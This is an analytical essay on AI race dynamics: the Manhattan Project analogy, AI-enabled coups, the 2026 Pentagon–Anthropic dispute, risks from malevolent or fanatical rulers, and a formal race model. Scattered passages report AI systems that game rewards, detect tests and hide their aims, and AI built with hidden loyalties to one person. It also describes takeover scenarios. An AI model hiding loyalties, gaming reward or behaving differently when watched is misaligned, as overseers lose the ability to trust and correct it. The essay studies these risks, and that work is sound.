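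German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. Their fear was reasonable because Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. But by the middle of 1942 the German authorities had decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept their programme small, while the American one grew to employ more than 100,000 people.

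In late 1944, the Allies learned how little the Germans had achieved when an intelligence mission captured scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around then because its original purpose was gone, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested their first bomb in July, and they dropped two on Japan in August. By then the project had other justifications, including ending the war with Japan and having an advantage over the Soviet Union.

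The scientists who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler had no say in who would control the bomb. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the decision to use it passed to Harry Truman, who had known almost nothing about the project as vice-president. An AI project that takes several years could easily outlast the leader who started it, and the next leader might be much worse.

The project also spurred on another dictator, Stalin. He had started a small atomic programme during the war, with help from his spies, and made it a priority after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, ten years after Einstein's letter. It would probably have built one eventually, since the physics was widely known, but the American bomb proved that such a weapon was possible and made getting one urgent.

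Racers can reply that nobody in 1939 could have known that the German programme would stall, and that doing nothing would have been disastrous if it hadn't. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to take over the world. That is some evidence that a democracy can be trusted with a lead, but weak evidence about superintelligence. A few bombs could destroy cities, but they could not govern a country or replace the soldiers and officials a conqueror would need.

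Even during the war, some people on the Manhattan Project thought fear of Hitler could not justify every risk. Some scientists had wondered whether the first test might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton later said it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Before the test, the scientists calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

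### If nobody could control it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk since the early 2000s, thinks this uncertainty makes the argument about better and worse winners irrelevant. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. MIRI doesn't think any developer could control such a system with present methods. If MIRI is right, a malevolent developer and a benevolent one would get the same result from building a superintelligence, because neither would control it.

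Rendall and colleagues are less certain, but they explain why control might fail. Developers reward an AI for what it does but know little about why it does it, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. Some current systems knowingly break rules to get a reward, and they can often tell when someone is testing them. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might harm people without hating them, because it needs resources that they also need.

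Experts are divided. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That is serious concern, but well short of MIRI's confidence that nobody could control superintelligence. Many racers expect AI to help solve the control problem, and if it does, the winner's values will matter a great deal.

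The case against racing doesn't depend on MIRI being right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that making AI obedient would deal with only one of the dangers. It would not prevent a war or stop the people in charge from using the AI to dominate everyone else.

80,000 Hours sees doubts about alignment as a deterrent, which might grow stronger if MIRI's view spread. But a ruler who put the risk at only 10 per cent might take the chance, especially if he cared more about power than about other people's lives.

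### Would restraint help the least scrupulous?

Such rulers are the basis of the racers' best reply. If careful developers slow down, the ones who don't care about safety may get there first. Rendall and colleagues concede that those prepared to abandon safety could win. They also describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors disagree about whether something is safe and the least cautious one decides for everybody by going ahead. (Whether competition generally favours reckless developers is a question for the formal models of races.)

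Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is least reliable in this case because it assumes that states want security, not conquest. A ruler who wanted to dominate others might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2. That is more than the 10 he would get from mutual restraint, so he would race even if he were certain that everyone else would hold back. Inspections could reveal his cheating but would not remove his reason to cheat. To do that, other countries would have to make the consequences of cheating bad enough to outweigh what he would gain.

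Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because no government is bound to race and each side's behaviour affects the other's. This is plausible for the Chinese government as it appears in 2026, but it would be much less so for a committed fanatic, who could take power during a race.

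But opposing racing doesn't require supporting a unilateral stop. A country can keep working on AI while it negotiates, avoids threatening its rivals, and puts more effort into safety. Rendall and colleagues also want countries to share what they learn about alignment, as the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No government benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. However, a method for making AI obedient would also give a ruthless government a more reliable weapon, whereas a nuclear lock mainly prevents accidents and theft.

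## The view that the threat lies inside the leading companies and governments

A ruthless government with an obedient superintelligence could be domestic rather than foreign. In *AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the people best placed to seize power with AI are the heads of leading AI companies, heads of state and senior military officials, even in established democracies. They consider the risk serious when several companies are about equally advanced, and much greater when a single project is far ahead.

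### Why coups have needed helpers

Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so in a crisis they side with whoever they expect to win. A general captures the radio station and announces victory to create that expectation. A tenth of the army may be enough for a coup if the rest can't tell what their colleagues think and stay out of the way. In the United States, soldiers expect one another to uphold the Constitution, so a general who told them to seize Congress would have great trouble persuading anyone he would win.

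Plotters also need people to cooperate after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with it. A ruler with enough capable AI could replace the people who refused to work. Some people doubt that any ruler could replace helpers so completely. Davidson and colleagues have in mind systems that surpass top human experts and robots that can do everything a soldier does, and they don't claim that the AI of 2025 could replace people this way.

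### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

An AI workforce could become loyal to one leader without anybody planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse legal but unethical instructions, but managers overrule them, saying this would slow the work down.

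Something similar could happen in an army. A president is commander-in-chief and so has a respectable reason to want military robots to obey him. If the designers train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, some robots could carry out illegal orders. A better rule is hard to write because two authorities may disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis, and generals may not want a robot that decides for itself which orders to obey. Davidson told AXRP that programming robots simply to obey the commander-in-chief might be completely legal under current law.

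An AI with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the ministry or army that used it while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think company leaders are the most likely to arrange this, ahead of officials and foreign agents. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them, though as of April 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to find. Nobody knows whether detection will keep up. Outside inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, and as AI takes over building AI, fewer employees will be around to notice a hidden loyalty.

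Exclusive access matters because AI is much less useful for seizing power if everyone else has it. A president's opponents could use their own AI to spot his manoeuvres and plan against them. But Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and fewer people inside each one to have full access. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the ones that are best at hacking or designing weapons. Researchers need access today because they build the models. If AI replaces them, a chief executive could keep the strongest systems for a handful of people and insist on using them unmonitored. Outsiders might not find out, since as of April 2025 companies did not have to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

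### Military AI and the slower route

If robots replaced soldiers, a plotter could use force without persuading anyone. He might already be at the top of a badly designed chain of command, or the robots might be secretly loyal to him, or he might hack into them. Davidson suggested on the podcast AXRP that controlling 10 per cent of the robots could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Requiring armed robots to do nothing in such a crisis, which sounds like a sensible safety rule, could therefore help the plotter.

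A company leader might instead build a private force. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, a company automates its own research, raises trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones. This route is the hardest to believe, because it requires years of technological progress within months and a government that lets the company build the factories.

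The slower route, an executive coup, has more historical precedent. An elected leader dismantles the checks on his own power, for example by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks mature democracies are much less secure against executive coups than against military ones.

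AI could help such a leader use the many legal powers that governments rarely use because they lack the staff. For example, cheap AI labour would let a president investigate every opponent for minor offences. AI officials wouldn't resign or talk to journalists. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would also depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich governments already do.

A small group could also gain control without a coup. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described a future United States that still holds elections, but where parties pick their candidates with biased AI systems run by big technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters choose whoever promises the most generous payments, while a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment. Hadshar still worries more about deliberate power grabs than about this kind of gradual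 change.

### How a race weakens the checks

Suppose American officials believe that China is three months behind. Each of the following steps would seem reasonable to them:

1. They fear that China will steal the strongest models, so they let fewer people use them or know what they can do. Most employees, legislators and outside researchers lose sight of the work.
2. They merge the leading companies into one national project to pool chips and improve security. No other American developer is then advanced enough to check the project's AI or offer an alternative to it.
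3. The project's leaders replace human researchers with AI because people are too slow. The researchers who might have refused an order or exposed it are gone.
4. Generals hear that China is about to deploy autonomous weapons, so they deploy their own before anyone has finished testing them or decided whose orders take priority.
5. When someone objects that all this makes a coup easier, officials answer that a coup is speculation and that China is three months behind.

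Davidson and colleagues describe most of these pressures, but a race could also have the opposite effect at some points. For example, fear of Chinese agents is a good reason to search military AI for hidden loyalties. Competition among American companies also works against the second step, because no company has exclusive access while several are equally advanced. A race between states is therefore the greater danger to checks at home, because it gives a government a reason to end the competition inside its own borders.

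One of their scenarios shows where the five steps could lead. In 2030 the US government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of all its leading AI work. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. Later he fears that Pentagon officials will turn superintelligence into a weapon, so he makes every new system secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state. Nobody can now remove him, though he isn't a sadist or a fanatic and may have prevented a war.

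In this story, America wins the race but its citizens lose their say in how they are governed. A lead over China does not preserve a democracy's ability to correct its mistakes if the person who controls the AI can ignore voters and courts. The lead also makes a coup more dangerous, because seizing control of the winning country could give the plotters power over everyone. Even their allies would be at risk. A general who backed a coup to protect his party's values might find that the new ruler could use AI to do the general's job and no longer needed him or his party.

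None of this makes a Chinese victory more attractive, because the same thing could happen in China, where a plotter at the top would have fewer checks to remove.

### Could a company overpower a state?

Cotra (2026) describes in *Could a company overpower nations?* how a company could reach this position by selling protection. People increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software developers already use it to find and fix security holes before attackers can use AI to find them, and auditors, police forces and armies may come to depend on it in the same way.

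This works while several companies are at about the same level, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been for the past couple of years. But in an intelligence explosion, the leader could pull so far ahead that other companies' AI would be useless against its own, and the government might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

The company could then sell its AI to the government. If that AI were loyal to the chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents were running the state. Or, instead of selling its AI, the company could use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

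Keeping several companies level would ensure that the government always has another supplier, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe, and that nobody can steer the gap between companies very precisely. She prefers rules on who can use a company's internal models and whom those models obey. Her argument depends heavily on fast progress, because if the leader's advantage grew slowly, the government would have time to notice its dependence and find another supplier.

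### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, a leading AI company, fought openly over who decides what military AI may do. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon had always banned two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

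On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". He gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

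Anthropic's supporters see a company acting as a check on a government. In Davidson's account, coups fail when the people whose help a leader needs refuse to give it, and here Anthropic, a supplier, refused two of the uses that would most help an aspiring autocrat. The word "lawful" also offers less protection than it seems to. Amodei told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, former military leaders and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

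On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising the government. She didn't believe officials feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed declaring it essential to national security. Officials kept negotiating with the company after the ban and were still discussing work with it on a newer model, Mythos.

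The Pentagon's supporters see a private firm trying to overrule an elected government. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) is a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. In it, Thayer argued that the armed forces can't plan properly if the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful uses of it, and that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

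The Pentagon was also concerned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a senior Pentagon official wrote that this made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood.

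On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case, under a different and broader law. Anthropic had said it has no "kill switch" for Claude, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. They also found no retaliation, because in their view the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

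Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at saboteurs. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Lin's ruling also remains in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree.

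The majority is right that whoever trains the next version of a model has a great deal of influence over what it will do, and anyone who worries about company leaders should take that point seriously. Hadshar told Qureshi that a well-meaning company might even use a secret loyalty to shut its systems down if a government tried to use them to seize power. No army could accept that from a supplier, even a well-meaning one. But there was no evidence that Anthropic had done this, and the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, as Lin said it was free to do. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

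Anthropic's refusal was also a rather weak check. The two bans existed only in a contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd can stop a massacre if the other soldiers refuse too, but a company's refusal achieves little if a competitor takes the contract. Hegseth had made this point about his other suppliers. Anthropic also told the court that refusing could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

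The case doesn't show that anyone in the government was planning a coup, or even illegal surveillance. It also doesn't settle who should decide. Hegseth, unlike Amodei, answers to an elected president, but a president who wanted to escape accountability to voters would also demand AI without a supplier's restrictions.

### Can states see and stop company leaders?

Sceptics can instead conclude from the dispute that worrying about chief executives is a mistake. A chief executive has no army, and his data centres have known addresses and need enormous amounts of electricity. The government went from an ultimatum to a federal ban in three days. Davidson and colleagues accept that today a government would notice any private army and shut it down long before it became dangerous. One reader, Linch, told Cotra that the government is much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully,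 than to be taken over by one.

This is a good objection to stories in which a chief executive seizes power with the AI of 2026. It is less convincing about later systems, because a state can stop a company only if it knows what the company has and can manage without it. A company that had automated its research could keep its progress secret from almost everyone. The government already showed mild dependence when the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and when the government kept discussing Mythos with a company it had called a threat. The dependence was only mild because other suppliers had models of similar quality, but the company in Cotra's scenario would have no such rivals.

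The objection also doesn't address the threat to people from their own government. A state that can stop an AI company can usually take it over, and Linch expected the executive branch to gain a great deal of control over what the most advanced AI is trained to do. A company's chief executive who wanted to rule would have to hide his plans from the police and the army, whereas a president already commands them and would need their cooperation only until AI could do their work.

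## The view that the winner's character and ideology matter most

If a ruler no longer needs anyone's cooperation, everyone else's future depends on what he wants. Althaus and Baumann built their 2020 argument around this point. Althaus later co-wrote *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which extends the argument to people whose beliefs make them dangerous even if their temperament doesn't. On this view, a victory by the United States, China or the most careful company could turn out well or terribly, depending on who was in charge.

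### Dark traits and fanatical beliefs

Althaus and Baumann looked for psychological traits that Hitler, Stalin and Mao seemed to share, and settled on the Dark Tetrad of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Stalin showed his Machiavellianism by repeatedly turning on old friends and comrades. All three dictators fed their narcissism with enormous personality cults. Psychopaths are bold and impulsive as well as callous. As for sadism, Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film of their deaths again and again.

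People who score highly on one of these traits tend to score highly on the others, and to be less honest, humble and altruistic than average. Some psychologists therefore think the traits share a common core, much as general intelligence seems to underlie different mental abilities.

Not every dark trait would help someone win control of an AI project. A widely used 20-item checklist for psychopathy covers two groups of traits. The first includes cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the second includes impulsiveness, anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who score high on the first group and low on the second, because they have the self-control to hide what they are like. Psychologists know little about such people, since many studies of psychopaths use prison inmates, who have been caught.

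According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatics' certainty usually rests on an authority they believe cannot be wrong. Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess said that "the Führer is always right", and the Khmer Rouge had a similar slogan about their organisation. The people fanatics consider evil can come to include those who disagree with them about details, such as the Trotskyists Stalin executed or the Muslims ISIS killed for being insufficiently pious. Some fanatics accept brutal means and even treat compassion as weakness and violence as a virtue.

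The most dangerous fanatics combine certainty, hatred and a willingness to use violence. A Nazi who was open to evidence might change his mind, one who hated nobody would have no motive for mass murder, and one who rejected violence would not act on his hatred. Strong convictions alone don't make a fanatic. Martin Luther King had radical views for his time, but he listened to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

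Yigal Amir assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 because he believed Rabin was giving away land God had promised to the Jews. He shot him after a public rally, where he had little chance of escape. Unlike the serial killer Ted Bundy, Amir acted for a cause, and his crime can be explained without a dark trait.

Malevolent people and fanatics would probably use a superintelligence differently. Most malevolent people have fairly self-centred wishes, so others might be able to strike a deal with them, and many would prefer not to have their malevolent traits. A fanatic is more likely to want the whole world to conform, to approve of that desire, and to see any compromise as betrayal.

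### Why an obedient AI could be worse

Disease, hunger and old age still kill far more people than cruelty does. Althaus and his colleagues expect this to change, because technology gradually removes the harms that nobody wants, leaving those that are deliberate. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation have already fallen sharply since 1800. If superintelligence ended most of the remaining unwanted harms, the amount of suffering in the world would depend mainly on the aims of whoever controlled the superintelligence.

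Even a disobedient AI that killed everyone would probably have no interest in human pain for its own sake, whereas an obedient one would carry out the wishes of a sadist, or of a fanatic who thought unbelievers deserved torment. So the worst futures may come from AI that does exactly what its owner wants. This claim is about extreme cases, and Althaus and his colleagues still think aligning AI is good overall, partly because most people are fairly kind.

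One safeguard might be to build AI that serves what its owner would want after learning more and thinking harder. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* tests this idea on an imaginary theocrat who gets a superintelligence in 2040, after a career of torturing and executing thousands of people. The AI could show him that his beliefs are false. But he doesn't think evidence should change them, and accepting that they are false would mean admitting that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that took his deepest wishes seriously might decide to spare him this and change the world to match his beliefs.

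The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed a well-known version of this idea, was more hopeful. He thought that terrorists wise enough to build an aligned superintelligence might also be wise enough to see that it should take everyone's values into account. But terrorists could steal the technology. They could also develop it without becoming any wiser, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons and Nazi Germany did with rockets. A fanatic might still agree to a process of reflection if he was sure it would prove him right, though fanatics are good at explaining away contrary evidence.

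Developers could also give an AI fixed principles that no owner can override, as Anthropic does to some extent by training its models on written principles. This seems safer, but somebody has to choose the principles, and a fanatic would choose his own doctrine. The approach would help most if several people with different views had to agree on the principles and nobody could secretly change them afterwards.

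### If the AI doesn't turn out as planned

A malevolent researcher, politician, spy or hacker could influence the most advanced AI in at least three ways without owning it.

The simplest way for a malevolent actor to cause a catastrophe with AGI is to make it serve aims that are already catastrophic. A second way starts with aims that are cruel but limited, and the system ends up pursuing worse ones. Suppose a dictator wants to punish the few hundred people who plotted against him. A system meant to work out what he would want on reflection might conclude that he wants to punish everyone who would have joined the plot if they had dared. A simple mistake in describing his wishes could have the same effect. The third way is sabotage, in which he might attack someone else's well-behaved system or build one with the opposite goals, instead of trying to give an AI his own values.

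The second and third ways matter because they don't require perfect control. They also suggest a reply to MIRI's argument that it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence, because mistakes may defeat good aims more easily than bad ones. A good future probably needs many things, such as freedom, health, friendship and variety, and an AI that left out just one of them could ruin it. A terrible future needs little more than minds that can suffer and something that keeps hurting them. A failed attempt to copy a kind person's values might therefore produce a world with nothing good in it, while a failed attempt to copy Hitler's might still produce a terrible world, even one that Hitler would have rejected.

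This is plausible for small mistakes. But an AI has to recognise people and keep them alive to torment them, so a larger mistake could easily leave it with goals that have nothing to do with people. It would then be no worse than any other uncontrolled AI. The argument also applies to kind developers, since a small error in their work could produce suffering too. For example, an AI that valued human life but not human welfare might keep people alive in misery.

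### What the atrocities since 1800 show

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* supports its case with a count of deaths from mass violence since 1800. The 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people killed 266 million altogether, and the ten deadliest account for 181 million of those deaths. Althaus and his colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of those ten events, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the regimes of Stalin and Mao, and the Second World War, which they count as three events. The other two are the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers, and King Leopold II's rule of the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed.

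They then classified the events that killed more than 500,000 people, which account for 253 million of the deaths, by motive and by type of government:

| | Deaths | Share of the 253 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | under 8 million | under 3% |

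The categories overlap, since 138 million of the deaths caused by fanatics happened under totalitarian regimes. The two rows on motive also leave out about 39 million deaths.

These figures cover only intentional killing, because Althaus and his colleagues want to know what powerful people do on purpose. They include the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, since they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. They leave out the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million people, and famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million. Althaus and Baumann had counted the Great Leap Forward among the atrocities of malevolent leaders. Including the omitted famines would raise the total to about 310 million, and the fanatics' share would be about 66 per cent if the Great Leap Forward counts as fanatical, or 56 per cent if it doesn't.

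The judgements about motive matter more. For the ten worst atrocities, Althaus and his colleagues asked whether fanaticism was "among the handful of most important causal factors". An event can pass that test even if rivalry, poverty or revenge did as much to cause it. They say they aren't historians and are unsure about many of the classifications. However, about 48 million deaths would have to be reclassified as non-fanatical before the fanatical share fell below half. Reclassifying the Taiping Rebellion, which killed more than 20 million people, would not be enough.

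The death tolls are also uncertain. Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* warns that estimates for wars and atrocities are highly debatable and that some revisions have been huge. The political scientist R. J. Rummel, whose figures appear in Reason, estimated that communist regimes murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, excluding combat deaths. That is almost as many as the 174 million in the table, which also covers fascists, religious fanatics, wars and the whole nineteenth century. Rummel put the fascist total at about 28 million. Both counts make fanatical regimes look extremely dangerous, but they differ too much to support an exact percentage.

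A list of atrocities also can't show how often fanatics commit them. That would require starting with a list of rulers, deciding which were fanatical or malevolent before they did much harm, and comparing what happened under each. Historians probably notice dark traits more readily in rulers who killed millions, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge.

Some evidence suggests that the person in charge makes a difference. Althaus and Baumann cite a study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, which found that when national leaders died in office from illness or accidents, economic growth often changed noticeably, mainly in autocracies. They also cite a study that found more altruistic US presidents were less likely to use military force, and they point to rulers such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, who inherited autocratic systems and used their power fairly well.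 None of this evidence measures mass killing directly, but it makes it hard to believe that Germany or the Soviet Union would have had the same history whoever led them.

### Is the problem the person or the power?

Critics think this focus on villains overlooks the conditions that let them do harm. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* on the forum LessWrong gave the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism as examples. The Mongols wanted an empire and tolerated other religions. They killed on an enormous scale because they had a much better way of fighting than their neighbours. The commenter thinks that ideology often has little influence, and that just as many people would have died without it.

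The authors replied that Genghis Khan may have believed heaven had given him the right to rule the world. They pointed out that the United States was far more powerful than any rival from about 1990 to 2015, one of the most peaceful periods for wars between states. They argued that what mattered was who had the power. The reader answered that people can only make sure a powerful and benevolent ruler, or AI, stays benevolent if they keep enough power to stop it.

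The reader's last point is the stronger one if power lasts for centuries. But smaller tyrannies could still arise if power were spread out, and the ruler's character would matter in each of them.

A similar dispute concerns institutions. South Koreans are more than 20 times as rich as North Koreans and far freer, although Korea was one country until the mid-twentieth century. Many people consider this good evidence that institutions matter most. Althaus and his colleagues reply that Kim Il Sung and his ideology created the North's institutions. That is largely true of how the regime began, but his family has kept it going for three generations, and a kinder heir might have struggled to change it. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader argued that Stalin, Hitler and Mao could do so much harm because they destroyed every means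 of holding them to account. The reader wanted to protect those means rather than try to filter out dangerous beliefs, and asked who would decide which beliefs count as fanatical.

### When liberal states kill

Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a Chinese-Indonesian doctoral student in sociology, raised the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66. Between 500,000 and a million people died in an anti-communist purge that Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. The United States was a liberal democracy and described its cause as freedom. Counting deaths by type of regime can easily miss a foreign sponsor's responsibility, because another government carries out the killings.

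In the same discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the authors agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility. They blamed fanatical anti-communism, which divided the world into good and evil and justified any means. They argued that liberal democracies commit such crimes by breaking their own rules, often in secret, and that a free press, courts and elections help expose the crimes later. Other readers objected that communists also say Stalin betrayed their principles.

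Democracies do have better ways of discovering and correcting their mistakes. But if every massacre sponsored by a liberal state becomes an example of fanaticism, it is hard to see what could count as evidence against the theory. Blaming fanaticism also weakens the case for trusting a democracy with a decisive lead, because if fear of communism could turn American officials into fanatics, fear of losing an AI race could do the same. Any correction would come too late for the victims, as it did in Indonesia.

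### Carelessness, and the danger of calling a rival evil

People can also do enormous harm without meaning to. Althaus and his colleagues think the deaths in the Great Leap Forward were mostly the unintended result of delusional ideas about farming. A well-meaning AI company that ignored a warning sign could kill everyone, and an AI might become spiteful by accident, because a willingness to carry out threats can be useful in competition. Careless people are far more common than sadists. Malevolence deserves separate attention mainly because it could lead to something worse than extinction, and because malevolent people are likely to be careless too. Someone who cares mostly about preventing extinction has less reason to treat malevolence as a special problem.

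The First World War is a useful warning about the AI race. Althaus and his colleagues attribute the war mainly to competition between states, which also drives the race.

Talking about malevolent rivals could make that competition worse. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, the worse it is to be left behind, the more confident each side must be that the other will hold back before doing so itself. If Americans believed that a Chinese victory meant permanent rule by a sadist, they might value that outcome at −1,000 instead of 0, and would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that China would hold back. Chinese leaders who thought the same about an American president would make the same calculation. Each side would then see the other's preparations as confirming its fears.

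*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives little support for describing the race with China in this way. It classes Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly fanatical, but calls China's government authoritarian and largely pragmatic. Althaus and his colleagues also warn against demonising fanatics, many of whom can change, and against trying to remove them from power whatever the consequences, since that could cause a war. They accept that their own circle could produce fanatics too, because a person who thinks trillions of future lives depend on the right side winning can justify almost anything.

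## Does competition reward recklessness? What the models and experiments show

Believing that a rival is evil makes a race more dangerous, and a simple mathematical model gives an idea of how much. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It shows how a race can make teams less careful even when they would all prefer to be careful. The model is crude, but many later ones build on it.

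### A leader with somebody close behind

Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that affects everyone.

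A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety of *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing anything below *s* − *D*. The leader's best choice follows from the payoffs, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write out in full:

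1. If the second team overtakes, it wins with a safety just under *s* − *D*, so its expected payoff is just under *s* − *D* too.
2. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* − *D* is more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

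For a lead of 0.2, this gives:

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*D*/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The same team wins with the same lead in every row, but it takes four times as much risk in the last row as in the first.

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same level of enmity. If the leader's enmity differs from the second team's, only the second team's matters here, because it determines how much risk that team would take to get ahead. A leader that its rivals distrust therefore has to take more risks to stay ahead than one they would find acceptable.

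### If the rival seems worse than disaster

An enmity above 1 means preferring a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues left this case out of their paper, but people might have that preference if they think their rival is a sadist who would rule for ever.

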